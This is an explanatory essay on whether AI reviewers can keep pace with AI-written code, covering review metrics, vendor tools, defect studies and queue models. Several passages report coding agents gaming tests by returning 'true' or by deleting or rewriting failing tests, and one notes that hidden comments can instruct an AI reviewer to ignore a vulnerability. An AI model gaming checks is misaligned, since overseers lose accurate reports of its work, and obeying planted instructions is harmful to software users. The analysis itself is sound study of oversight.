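# Using AI to audit AI-written code, and whether review can keep pace with generation

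## Code review and the ways to pair writers with reviewers

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. Companies and open-source projects use it to catch mistakes and to keep more than one person familiar with each part of the code. For most of its history, people both wrote and reviewed the code. At some companies, AI systems now write most new code, faster than people can read it, and AI systems have begun to review code too. Engineers disagree about how much of the reviewing AI should do, and much of the disagreement is about which pairing of writers and reviewers lets fewer defects into the finished software.

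A software project keeps its files and the history of every change in a repository. To change the files, a developer edits a copy and opens a pull request, which submits the edits for review before anyone merges them into the codebase. The pull request shows the diff, a line-by-line list of what the change adds and removes. The reviewer reads the diff, works out what the change is for, looks for ways it could go wrong, and leaves comments. The author then answers or revises. Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the change, and later developers build on it.

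Unlike code review, testing runs the code and compares the result with an expected one. A test suite is therefore an oracle, a mechanical means of telling correct behaviour from incorrect, but only for behaviour that somebody thought to test. Static analysis checks code against fixed rules without running it; a linter, for instance, flags an argument that a function never uses. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a fault that such checks can miss, in which a one-line cleanup renames a notification from "completed" to "done". The code compiles, but other programs that listen for the old name stop receiving the notification. An experienced reviewer who remembers those programs would object.

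An audit is any systematic search of code for defects, before or after merging, so review is one kind of audit. A security audit usually comes later and searches merged code, often a whole codebase, for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Reviews and security audits can overlap. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a review of an encryption change in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, in which the AI reviewer reported an older bug in neighbouring code that silently wiped a cache of encryption keys at every sync.

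### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose a pull request contains 10 defects. The reviewer reports 8 findings, of which 5 are real defects and 3 are false alarms. Recall is the share of the defects that the reviewer finds, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. Precision is the share of the findings that are real, here 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. If the team fixes those 5 defects and merges, the other 5 become escaped defects, meaning defects that pass review and reach the merged code. Precision is easier to measure because a person can check each finding. Measuring recall requires knowing the total number of defects, which nobody knows for real code.

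Both figures describe only the changes that the reviewer looked at. Coverage, the share of changes that a given kind of reviewer examines, matters just as much. If 100 pull requests like the one above contain 1,000 defects in total, a reviewer with 50% recall who examines 40 of the requests finds 200 defects. A reviewer with 30% recall who examines all 100 finds 300.

### How an AI reviewer works

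An AI reviewer is a language model with instructions and, in the stronger versions, tools for searching and running code. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for teams building their own reviewer with the company's coding agent Codex, describes a script that starts when someone opens or updates a pull request. The script gives the model the list of changed files, the diff with five lines of context around each edit, and short instructions to flag only actionable problems that the change introduces, put severe ones first, and cite exact lines.

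The diff alone is a poor basis for review, since many faults lie in how a change interacts with code elsewhere. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms once OpenAI gave it the whole repository and let it execute code. With that access, a model can guess where a fault might be and check each guess. For example, suppose a change makes a function return nothing when a customer record is missing. The model searches for every place that calls the function and finds one that uses the result without checking it. It can then run a short piece of test code to see whether that caller crashes.

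Anthropic's product divides this work among several agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, the agents run in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue. A separate step then checks the possible issues they find against the code's actual behaviour to remove false positives.

Filtering also involves a choice about what is worth a person's time. Trębacz and colleagues express it as an expected value. If *p* is the probability that a finding is correct, the reviewer should favour findings that maximise

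*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of human verification) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

To use invented numbers, if catching a real bug early saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 10, and a false alarm loses the equivalent of another 15 in time and trust, the expression is positive only when *p* exceeds one third. A model that reports every possible bug will have higher recall but will also waste more of its readers' time. OpenAI says it deliberately gave up some recall for precision.

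The remaining findings appear on the pull request as comments on specific lines. In OpenAI's guide, each finding has a title, an explanation, a priority and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the model adds an overall verdict on whether the change is correct. Anthropic's version removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity, but doesn't approve or block the change. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. A person still has to decide whether each finding is real and worth fixing, a step known as adjudication.

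### Five arrangements

The baseline is the old one, in which a person writes and another person reviews. Once AI writes the code, four arrangements are possible.

| Arrangement | Writer | Who examines the change before merging |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Person | Another person |
| Human-only review | AI | A person |
| AI-only review | AI | An AI reviewer |
| Combined review | AI | An AI reviewer and a person |
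| No review | AI | Nobody |

The software engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that when humans wrote the code, review kept pace without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. With human-only review of AI-written code, AI writes the code faster, but the reviewers read no faster than before.

The vendors officially recommend combined review. Anthropic leaves approval to people, and Srikanth calls OpenAI's tool "an additional reviewer" alongside tests and required approvals. But OpenAI has made human review optional in at least one of its own projects. *Harness engineering* describes how engineers tell Codex to review its own changes, request reviews from other agents and keep revising until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. Osmani describes a solo developer, formerly a senior engineer at Meta, who ships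 around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. He writes detailed plans beforehand and has an automated gate check the code.

Teams seldom adopt a policy of merging code without review. It tends to happen when the review queue grows too long. Osmani cites a 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges as teams adopted AI, though the figure comes from Faros AI, which sells into this market. The categories can also blur in practice. If a person approves a change without reading it because the AI reviewer raised no objection, the team has AI-only review, whatever its rules say.

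An AI reviewer can be the model that wrote the code (same-model review) or a different one (cross-model review). OpenAI uses same-model review. Trębacz and colleagues state that the Codex writer and the Codex reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks.

### How much code AI writes and reviews

The highest figures for AI's share of new code are self-reported by companies that build the models. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, put it at 75% of new code at Google, all of it approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives a figure of 25% for October 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also states that the typical engineer there merged eight times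 as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Srikanth wrote in July 2026 that the weekly number of pull requests at OpenAI had more than doubled since the fourth quarter.

Outside these companies the visible share is far smaller. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces that coding agents leave in commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. In projects with at least one such trace, AI-attributed commits rose from 1.6% of activity (excluding conventional bots) in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. These figures are lower bounds because many tools leave no trace. Searching for Claude Code's own account name, the method most adoption studies use, recovered only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus found by combining methods.

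AI reviewing has grown along with AI writing, by the companies' own counts. GitHub made its Copilot reviewer generally available in April 2025 (*Copilot code review now generally available*, 2025). About a year later, GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that it performed more than one in five code reviews on the platform and that over 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request. OpenAI has AI review every internal pull request and said in October 2025 that its reviewer also handled more than 100,000 external ones a day. Anthropic runs its own reviewer on nearly every internal change. Microsoft reported using an AI reviewer on over 600,000 pull requests a month, almost 90% of the total, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is using AI copilot internally for code reviews*. These figures all measure coverage, not how many defects the reviewers found.

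### Defects in AI-written and human-written code

The most widely quoted comparison of AI and human code comes from CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests, 320 labelled as co-authored by AI and 150 that it treated as human. The AI pull requests averaged 10.83 findings each and the human ones 6.45, a ratio of about 1.7. Logic and correctness findings were about 75% more common in the AI group, security findings about 1.5 times as common, and readability findings more than three times as common.

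CodeRabbit counted the issues with its own tool, so the totals include any false alarms the tool raised. They are also totals per pull request, so longer changes tend to have more issues. The tool counted 240 critical issues per 100 human-written pull requests, or more than two in the average change, which suggests that it flags issues liberally. If the false alarms fall evenly on AI-written and human-written pull requests, the ratio between the two groups could still be roughly right. But an automated reviewer may also react to the style of AI-written code, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which is the case.

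Academic studies that compare human and AI code using static analysers have mixed results. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human code with the output of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive and contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human code had more maintainability problems. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which used similar methods, human-written Python triggered 429,247 warnings, more than the code from ChatGPT or DeepSeek-Coder but fewer than the code from Qwen. Many of these warnings were for issues such as unused arguments, which seldom break anything, and the models are from an older generation than the agents now in use.

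Studies that track bugs in code after it is merged show more favourable results for AI. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, matched 2,275 merged pull requests by five coding agents with 2,275 by people, all from popular Python repositories, and checked how often each group introduced a bug. The agents' rates were comparable or lower, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The design favours the agents because developers gave them mostly repetitive, well-defined tasks and because the sample contains only merged work. In the wider dataset, developers had rejected 2,135 of the agents' 9,428 pull requests. The comparison therefore excludes bugs that reviewers caught before merging.

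Khosravani and Mockus used a rougher measure on a much larger scale. For each bug fix made by a person, they looked at who had last changed the same file. Claude Code had made that last change about a third as often as its share of commits would predict, and two other agents, OpenHands and Aider, about 0.4 and 0.6 times as often. People also reverted Claude Code's commits less often than human ones (1.1% against 1.6%), though OpenHands's commits were reverted more often than human ones. The bug-fix measure includes only fixes by people, however, and more than half of Claude Code's commits were themselves labelled as fixes, so the measure leaves out bugs that agents both introduced and repaired.

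*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines whether developers at a single company had to go back and fix their AI-written changes. Developers opened a bug-fix pull request within a week of an AI-written change about five percentage points more often than after other changes. They also opened new-feature pull requests about five points more often, which suggests that they were simply busier, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The study has no data on which files each fix touched, and it describes the result as suggestive.

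By contrast, Osmani cites Faros AI's March 2026 data on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams moved from low to high AI use. Those teams also reviewed less of the code they merged, so the rise could come from worse code, less review or both.

There is very little evidence on the models of 2026. The agents in the Python study date from before late November 2025. Anthropic writes that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and "roughly at parity" by June 2026. This summarizes opinion within the company, where there was no full consensus, and is not based on a published defect count. Even if the code has reached parity per line, an engineer who merges eight times as much of it at the old defect rate brings eight times as many defects to review. Anthropic cautions that line counts overstate the gain in productivity,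 but reviewers still have to check the additional lines.

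## The arguments for and against having AI review AI-written code

People debating who should review AI-written code often conflate three arguments. One concludes that AI has to take part in review, another that human-only review is dangerous, and the third that AI-only review is dangerous. All three conclusions could be true at once.

### The argument that AI review is necessary

1. AI systems produce more code than people have time to read carefully.
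2. Some of the code that nobody reads carefully contains defects that matter.
3. AI reviewers find a useful share of those defects.
4. No other check, such as testing or adding human reviewers, finds enough of them.
5. Teams will not cut their output to what people can read.
6. Therefore AI has to take part in reviewing the code.

Trębacz and colleagues on OpenAI's verification team, which built the company's AI reviewer, write that the volume of code "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight" and that developers can't simply assume the systems producing it are trustworthy. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz describes an "oh no zone", where AI can produce more code than people can verify. More than a severe bug, the obvious danger, Trębacz fears that people will produce so much code that they stop understanding what it does, and that subtle failures will then build up unnoticed.

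Premise 1 has some support beyond the AI companies' own statements. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company where AI tools are widely available. Of the 911 who answered the question, 62% agreed that it was difficult to keep up with the code they were expected or wanted to review, and 18% disagreed. The median respondent already spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. If output doubled, reading all of it with the same care would take 12 to 20 hours a week, which makes hiring or reassigning enough human reviewers expensive.

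People at opposite ends of the debate agree that coding agents can pass tests without writing correct code. The AI team at StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, doesn't allow people to review code. StrongDM co-founder McCarthy (2026) recalls in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's coding agent passed narrow tests by writing functions that just returned "true". OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, wants a person to approve every AI-generated change. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that agents get test suites to pass by deleting the failing tests, weakening them, or rewriting them to expect the buggy behaviour. It adds that a pass gives no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

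Premise 3 depends on the recall of AI reviewers. Premise 5 is a prediction about what teams will choose to do, and some engineers think teams should choose differently.

Even if all five premises hold, the argument only rules out review by humans alone. It leaves open whether AI should review code by itself or together with people. Trębacz and colleagues don't take it as a reason for people to stop reading code. They call their reviewer "a support tool, not a replacement for careful judgment" and treat it as one of several layers of defence, along with measures such as monitoring the reasoning and actions of the agent that writes the code.

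AI review may not relieve the shortage of human attention either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. This result is weak evidence about defects, and the busiest developers may be the most likely to adopt the tool, which could hide a benefit. But checking the AI reviewer's findings takes some of the time the tool saves.

### The argument against human-only review

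1. Agents can multiply the amount of code a team produces, but the hours its members can spend on review don't grow to match.
2. As the queue gets longer, people skip some changes and skim others.
3. They still approve the changes, and their colleagues take an approval to mean that someone checked the code.
4. Therefore human-only review lets through more and more defects while looking as safe as it did before.

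*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest case against relying on people to review AI-written code. Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, calls the combination of AI coding and human review "a dead end". A language model can produce hundreds of lines that look right and fit together but contain a subtle error. To find it, a reviewer might have to run the whole test suite or trace how data moves through the program, which people reading a diff seldom do. Because the code looks correct, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take hours, the reviewer approves it.

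Research on automation gives reasons to expect this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of that research and argues that having a person in the loop does not make oversight reliable. People who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving (approval fatigue). They also tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias). The longer they rely on the system, the more they lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues still want to keep human oversight, and they propose repairing it with deliberate pauses that make the overseer think, rotation so that nobody approves requests for too long, and practice that keeps people's skills up.

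Monperrus offers no new data, and the evidence for rubber-stamping is thin. The paper cited for it, from 2015, studied reviews of human-written code at Microsoft and found that reviewers rarely caught deep logical bugs. If that is right, it weakens the case for human review in general, but it also means that approvals gave less assurance than they seemed to long before AI wrote any code. Premise 2 isn't inevitable either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that on public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Those figures don't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

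This argument also doesn't show that people should stop reviewing. Calling human-only review "the dangerous arrangement" implies that an alternative is safer, but the premises show only that human-only review gets worse as output grows. They don't establish that AI-only review is any better. An AI reviewer that examined every change and missed every bug would be worse than a tired person who read half the changes. The premises also don't count against combining human and AI review.

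Monperrus argues that human code review will eventually stop being worth its cost, and believes that for routine changes it already has. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and often wait more than a day for comments on their own code. As AI reviewers improve, fewer defects remain that only a person would catch, while the person's time costs as much as ever. People would then review only high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

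This argument has the right form, but it lacks a count of the defects that only a person would have caught. Its evidence of AI ability is also indirect. Monperrus notes that the best agents resolve over 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, but that benchmark measures how well they fix code, not how well they review it. The cited studies of code review date from 2022 and 2023, so they may well understate what current systems can do.

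StrongDM's AI team goes further than Monperrus by making no exception for risky changes. Its charter forbids people to write or review code. Instead, they specify what the software should do and step in when the system as a whole goes wrong, which the company calls "intent specification and systems-level correction".

McCarthy describes what replaced review. After its agent cheated on tests, the team wrote "scenarios", each describing something a user would want to do from start to finish. The team often keeps them outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't rewrite them to suit its code. A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team also had agents build working imitations of the services its software connects to, including Slack, Jira and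 Google Docs.

This is a serious attempt to replace reading code with checking behaviour. It can still miss problems that no scenario covers, such as a security hole that ordinary users never run into. The judge is also a language model, so it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. The team's experience shows that a company can work this way, but McCarthy doesn't report how many defects got through, so it is unclear how safe the result is.

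### The argument against AI-only review

1. An AI reviewer is likely to miss some of the same defects that the AI writer failed to avoid, especially when both are the same model.
2. People nevertheless treat a clean AI review as a sign that the code is safe.
3. If nobody reads the code, nobody understands it well enough to fix it quickly when it fails, and nobody can properly answer for it.
4. Therefore AI-only review lets through defects that people neither expect nor know how to deal with.

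Even Monperrus, the strongest critic of human review, accepts premise 1 as a risk. Monperrus suggests having several different models review each change and merging it only if they agree, but this helps only to the extent that the models miss different problems. Monperrus also concedes that AI reviewers have a weakness human reviewers don't. An attacker can hide instructions in a comment or variable name that tell the model to ignore a vulnerability, and nobody has a complete defence against this.

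The people who build these tools worry about premise 2. Trębacz reports that some developers already rely on the AI reviewer for verification and may take its approval to mean that the code is safe to deploy. Premise 2 parallels premise 3 in the argument against human-only review. In both cases, people trust an approval more than the checking behind it justifies, so we can't judge which arrangement is worse from false assurance alone.

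OWASP puts the most weight on responsibility. It wants every AI-generated change to have a human owner and to be approved by a developer who has reviewed and understood it. It also tells teams to record who approved each change and which model and version wrote it, and not to treat an AI's approval as a substitute for human review. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules invert the way we assign responsibility for what software does and that existing regulation isn't ready for this.

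Monperrus replies that ethical questions belong in planning the software and monitoring it after release, and that reviewing individual pull requests was never the right place to settle them. Part of this reply seems right. A company can accept liability for code that none of its staff has read, just as it accepts liability for components it buys. A developer who approves a change without understanding it can be blamed for defects but doesn't reduce their number.

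People's understanding of the code is harder to replace, because somebody has to work out why software fails. But keeping people in review doesn't guarantee that they understand it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, at a company where people still review code, 49% of respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain their changes when asked, while 26% said less often.

According to its *General Resolution* (2026), Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, expects contributors to "understand, review, test, and, where appropriate, modify" AI-assisted output before submitting it, and makes them responsible for what they submit. This is looser than the rule Newman and colleagues attribute to both Debian and OWASP, which is that humans must review all pull requests. Debian's developers chose the policy in August 2026 in a vote on eight proposals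 about AI. It neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, and it beat its closest rival by 203 votes to 148.

Debian's policy requires a person to read the code, but that person can be the one who prompted the AI to write it, and no second reviewer is required. Disclosure of AI use is voluntary, so someone checking a patch still has only the diff to go by, as Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out. The policy rules out AI-only review but provides much less independent checking than OWASP's.

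The arguments against human-only review and AI-only review can both be right, and anyone who accepts both arguments will favor combining human and AI review. Whether the combination is worth the extra cost depends on how many defects each arrangement misses.

### Counting escaped defects

A simple formula sets out what we would need to know:

escaped defects = *N* × *d* × (1 − *c* × *r*)

Here *N* is the number of changes, *d* the average number of defects per change, *c* the reviewer's coverage and *r* the reviewer's recall on the changes examined. Multiplying *c* by *r* gives the share of all defects that the reviewer catches, and the rest escape.

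The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose a team used to produce 100 changes a month, and AI has doubled this to 200 without changing the number of defects per change. The human reviewers now read 60% of changes instead of 90%, and because they are rushed, they find 35% of the defects in what they read instead of 50%. The AI reviewer reads every change and finds half of the defects.

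| Arrangement | *N* | *d* | *c* | *r* | Escaped defects | Per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 100 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 0.110 |
| Human-only review | 200 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 31.6 | 0.158 |
| AI-only review | 200 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.100 |
| Combined review | 200 | 0.2 | both of the above | both of the above | 15.8 | 0.079 |

The AI reviewer misses 20 defects. People catch 21% of all defects (0.6 × 0.35). If their misses are independent of the AI's, they also catch 21% of those 20, so combined review leaves 15.8 undetected.

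In this example, AI-only review lets slightly fewer defects through per change than the old human baseline, but the total number of escaped defects nearly doubles because there are twice as many changes. A company could truthfully report that its average change had become safer while its customers ran into more bugs.

The ranking of the three ways of reviewing the AI's code depends on coverage and recall, because *N* and *d* are the same for all three. Human-only review would beat AI-only review if the AI reviewer found fewer than 21% of the defects. It would also beat AI-only review if people caught more than half of all defects, but at 60% coverage they would need a recall of over 83%.

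The number of defects that escape combined review depends on how much the two reviewers' misses overlap. If people find only defects that the AI reviewer also found, they add nothing, and 20 escape. If they find only defects it missed, 11.6 escape.

Adding an AI reviewer can let more defects escape if it makes people review less carefully. Suppose the AI finds only 15% of defects, and people trust it so much that their own catch rate drops from 21% to 5%. Then 32.3 defects escape, slightly more than with human-only review. If the AI finds half the defects, this can't happen in the example, because only 20 would escape even if people stopped reviewing altogether.

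*N* and *d* matter when we compare the present with the past. If AI-written changes had half as many defects as human-written ones, AI-only review would let through 10 defects in total, just below the old baseline of 11. Otherwise, combined review would get back down to 11 only if people kept up their old coverage and recall at twice the volume, or if the AI reviewer's recall rose to about 65%.

The formula counts a misleading error message and a leak of customer data as one defect each, so a team should calculate it separately for serious defects. It also assumes that the changes people skip are as risky as the ones they read, though a sensible team reads the risky ones first. It leaves out false alarms and whether anyone understands the code afterwards.

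### Limiting output to what people can read

A team could also reject premise 5 of the argument for AI review and write less code. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, the developer Zechner (2026) tells other developers to limit the code their agents generate each day to what they can review, and to write the architecture and other defining parts of a system by hand. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), who quotes this advice, agrees that codebases now change faster than people can reason about them, and calls the result "cognitive debt". *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* (2026) suggests a different limit, under which a team merges a change only once one of its members understands it.

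Limiting output keeps the number of escaped defects low. Suppose the invented team lets AI write its code but holds output at 100 changes a month, and people review them as carefully as they used to. Then 11 defects escape, the same as in the old baseline and fewer than in any of the arrangements with 200 changes. If the team also uses the AI reviewer, and its misses are independent of the human reviewers' misses, the number falls to 5.5. So a team that limits its output may no longer need AI review, but could still benefit from it.

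The obvious drawback is that the team gives up 100 changes. Some would have been features that customers wanted, and others would have fixed bugs. When a security hole stays open for another month because the fix is waiting for a reader, that is a real harm that the formula leaves out. Monperrus objects to human review partly because it throws away much of the productivity that AI coding provides.

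How much a team loses by slowing down depends on what the additional code is worth, which may be less than its volume suggests. Osmani cites figures from GitClear, a company that analyses code repositories, in which AI use was associated with about four times as much code but only about a tenth more value. GitClear attributes part of that gain to stronger developers being more likely to use AI. *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* adds that when agents generate changes faster than a team's deployment system can process them, writing code faster leads to fewer successful deployments. A team in that position could slow down and lose very little.

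Limits are also hard to keep. A company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't, and in the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% of respondents felt pressure to speed up reviews more often than before AI, while 13% felt it less often. Milder limits may be easier to sustain. Of the developers asked about workflows, 18% said that they or others blocked very large pull requests or made authors split them. The study measured how helpful people found such rules, but not whether fewer defects escaped.

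Debian's developers voted on a proposal to ban AI-assisted contributions. Its supporters wrote that Debian does not exist "to generate as much code as possible requiring manual review" by a shrinking group of volunteers. They admitted that a ban could be difficult to enforce and were counting on good faith. The proposal needed three times as many votes for it as against, but got 144 for and 257 against. Because it also raised copyright and ethical objections, we can't infer from the vote what Debian's developers would think of a limit based on review capacity alone.

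## What happens to human review when AI writes the code

If a team doesn't limit its output, having more AI-written changes to review can weaken human review. People may examine a smaller share of the changes, which lowers coverage, and miss more of the defects in the changes they do examine, which lowers recall. A project's records show coverage fairly well, but to measure recall, researchers have to plant defects in code and see how often people find them.

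### How a review queue builds up

Reviewers are a service with a line in front of it, so the mathematics of queues applies to them. In the simplest model, authors submit changes at random times, at an average rate of λ per day. Reviewers take the changes one at a time and can get through an average of μ per day. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from submission to the end of review, in days, is

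1/(μ − λ).

Multiplying that time by λ gives the average number of changes waiting or under review. The table shows both figures for a team that can review 10 changes a day.

| Changes arriving per day | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 16 | Keeps growing | Grows by 6 a day |

With 8 arrivals a day, a change takes half a day on average, of which a tenth of a day is review and the rest is waiting. Changes arrive in bunches and some take longer than others, so a line forms even when the team has time to spare. Idle hours on quiet days can't be saved for busy ones, so delays rise steeply near full capacity. Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5, an increase of less than 20%, quadruples the average time.

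When 16 changes arrive each day, the formula no longer applies, because the team falls behind by 6 changes a day. After 20 working days, the backlog is 120 changes, and a new change waits behind 12 days of work.

In real teams, reviewers don't take changes strictly in order, some can't review unfamiliar code, and authors may submit less when they see a long queue. But no team can keep receiving more changes than it reviews indefinitely, because the backlog would keep growing.

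If a team's output doubles from 8 changes a day to 16 and its reviewers can handle only 10, it can let changes wait, but that only works for a temporary surge. It can add reviewers, and a capacity of 18 a day would bring the average time to clear review back to half a day. It can merge half of the changes without human review, which returns the reviewers' load to 8 a day. Or the existing reviewers can skim, but they would have to spend 44% less time on each change to get through 18 a day. Skipping review shows up in the team's records as lower coverage, but skimming leaves little evidence, since an approval looks the same however long the reviewer spent on it.

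### A company that doubled its output

The company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* did all four to some extent. It is a mid-sized business software firm with several hundred engineers and no cap on spending for AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

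To estimate how much AI raised output, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. As an invented example, suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose AI use didn't change go from 20 to 22 in the same months. The researchers would attribute 4 of the 6 additional pull requests to AI, because the colleagues' increase suggests that the other 2 would have happened anyway. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could make this comparison month by month.

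They found that output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026. Two alternative estimators gave smaller and statistically uncertain effects for adoption. Unadjusted output per active developer had about doubled by April 2026.

Because more people were also contributing, the total number of pull requests more than tripled.

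| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people only approved, without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

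The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code because the total number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 over the same length of time, and about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase. But people also reviewed more pull requests than before, about 211 for every 89 in early 2025.

Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read a change carefully and find nothing to comment on, so this doesn't prove that they were skimming. But if they had read the additional changes as closely as the old ones, we would expect them to have commented on more pull requests.

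The delays followed the pattern of an overloaded queue. At the worst point in 2025, one in ten merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. This delay eased in early 2026 because more changes bypassed careful review, some under a late policy of letting AI review approve changes automatically. Among pull requests on which a person commented, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

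These review figures are company-wide trends with no comparison group. The difference-in-differences design supports the claim that AI raised output, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in human review was caused by AI and how much by management's decisions about which changes needed a human reviewer.

#### What flat revert rates can show

The records do not show the rise in reverts and repairs that we would expect if weaker human review had let many more bad changes through. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and the small increase in bug fixes after AI-written changes was matched by an increase in new features.

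If human reviewers had been stopping many changes that visibly broke the product, and nothing had replaced their review, reverts would probably have jumped. They did not, which is evidence against that possibility.

Revert counts can miss smaller or less visible harm. Suppose that of every 1,000 changes, 50 contain an escaped defect, and that developers revert 10, of which 5 had a defect and 5 were simply unwanted. If weaker review then lets through 20% more defects, 60 will escape instead of 50, but reverts will rise only from 10 to 11, which is too small a change to notice in a company's monthly figures.

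Developers also revert only what somebody has noticed, and when fewer people read the code, fewer have a chance to spot a security hole that no attacker has found yet. Developers also often repair a defect with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. The additional fixes could be repairs to new AI-written code or to old bugs that developers finally had time for. The increase could also be partly an artefact, because the researchers classified pull requests mainly by title and AI tools write titles that are easier to classify.

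But flat reverts aren't evidence of hidden damage either. The AI reviewer, which examined 84% of pull requests by the end, may have caught what people used to catch. The human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much, or developers may have given AI the safer changes. Without a count of defects, the study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Review records on GitHub

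In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collected merged pull requests from 2,135 public repositories of 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than the author submitted a formal review within eight weeks, even if the review contained no comments.

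On this measure, human review of ordinary pull requests has hardly changed. People reviewed about 77% of them in early 2024 and 79% of those without detectable AI use in June 2026. They reviewed fewer of the AI-written ones, 71%. But the gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of pull requests, which suggests that a few very busy repositories account for it.

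Human review fell sharply for the busiest accounts. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to about 15%. The accounts' volume suggests automation, but the researchers didn't check how much of the code AI wrote.

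Human coverage across all three groups, calculated from the study's monthly counts, fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. But among the 332 repositories active in every quarter, it rose from 76% to 78%. The decline therefore comes from newer or less regularly active repositories.

In early 2024, human reviewers left about 4 comments on specific lines per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, this had fallen to 1.8 for code without detectable AI use and 1.4 for AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

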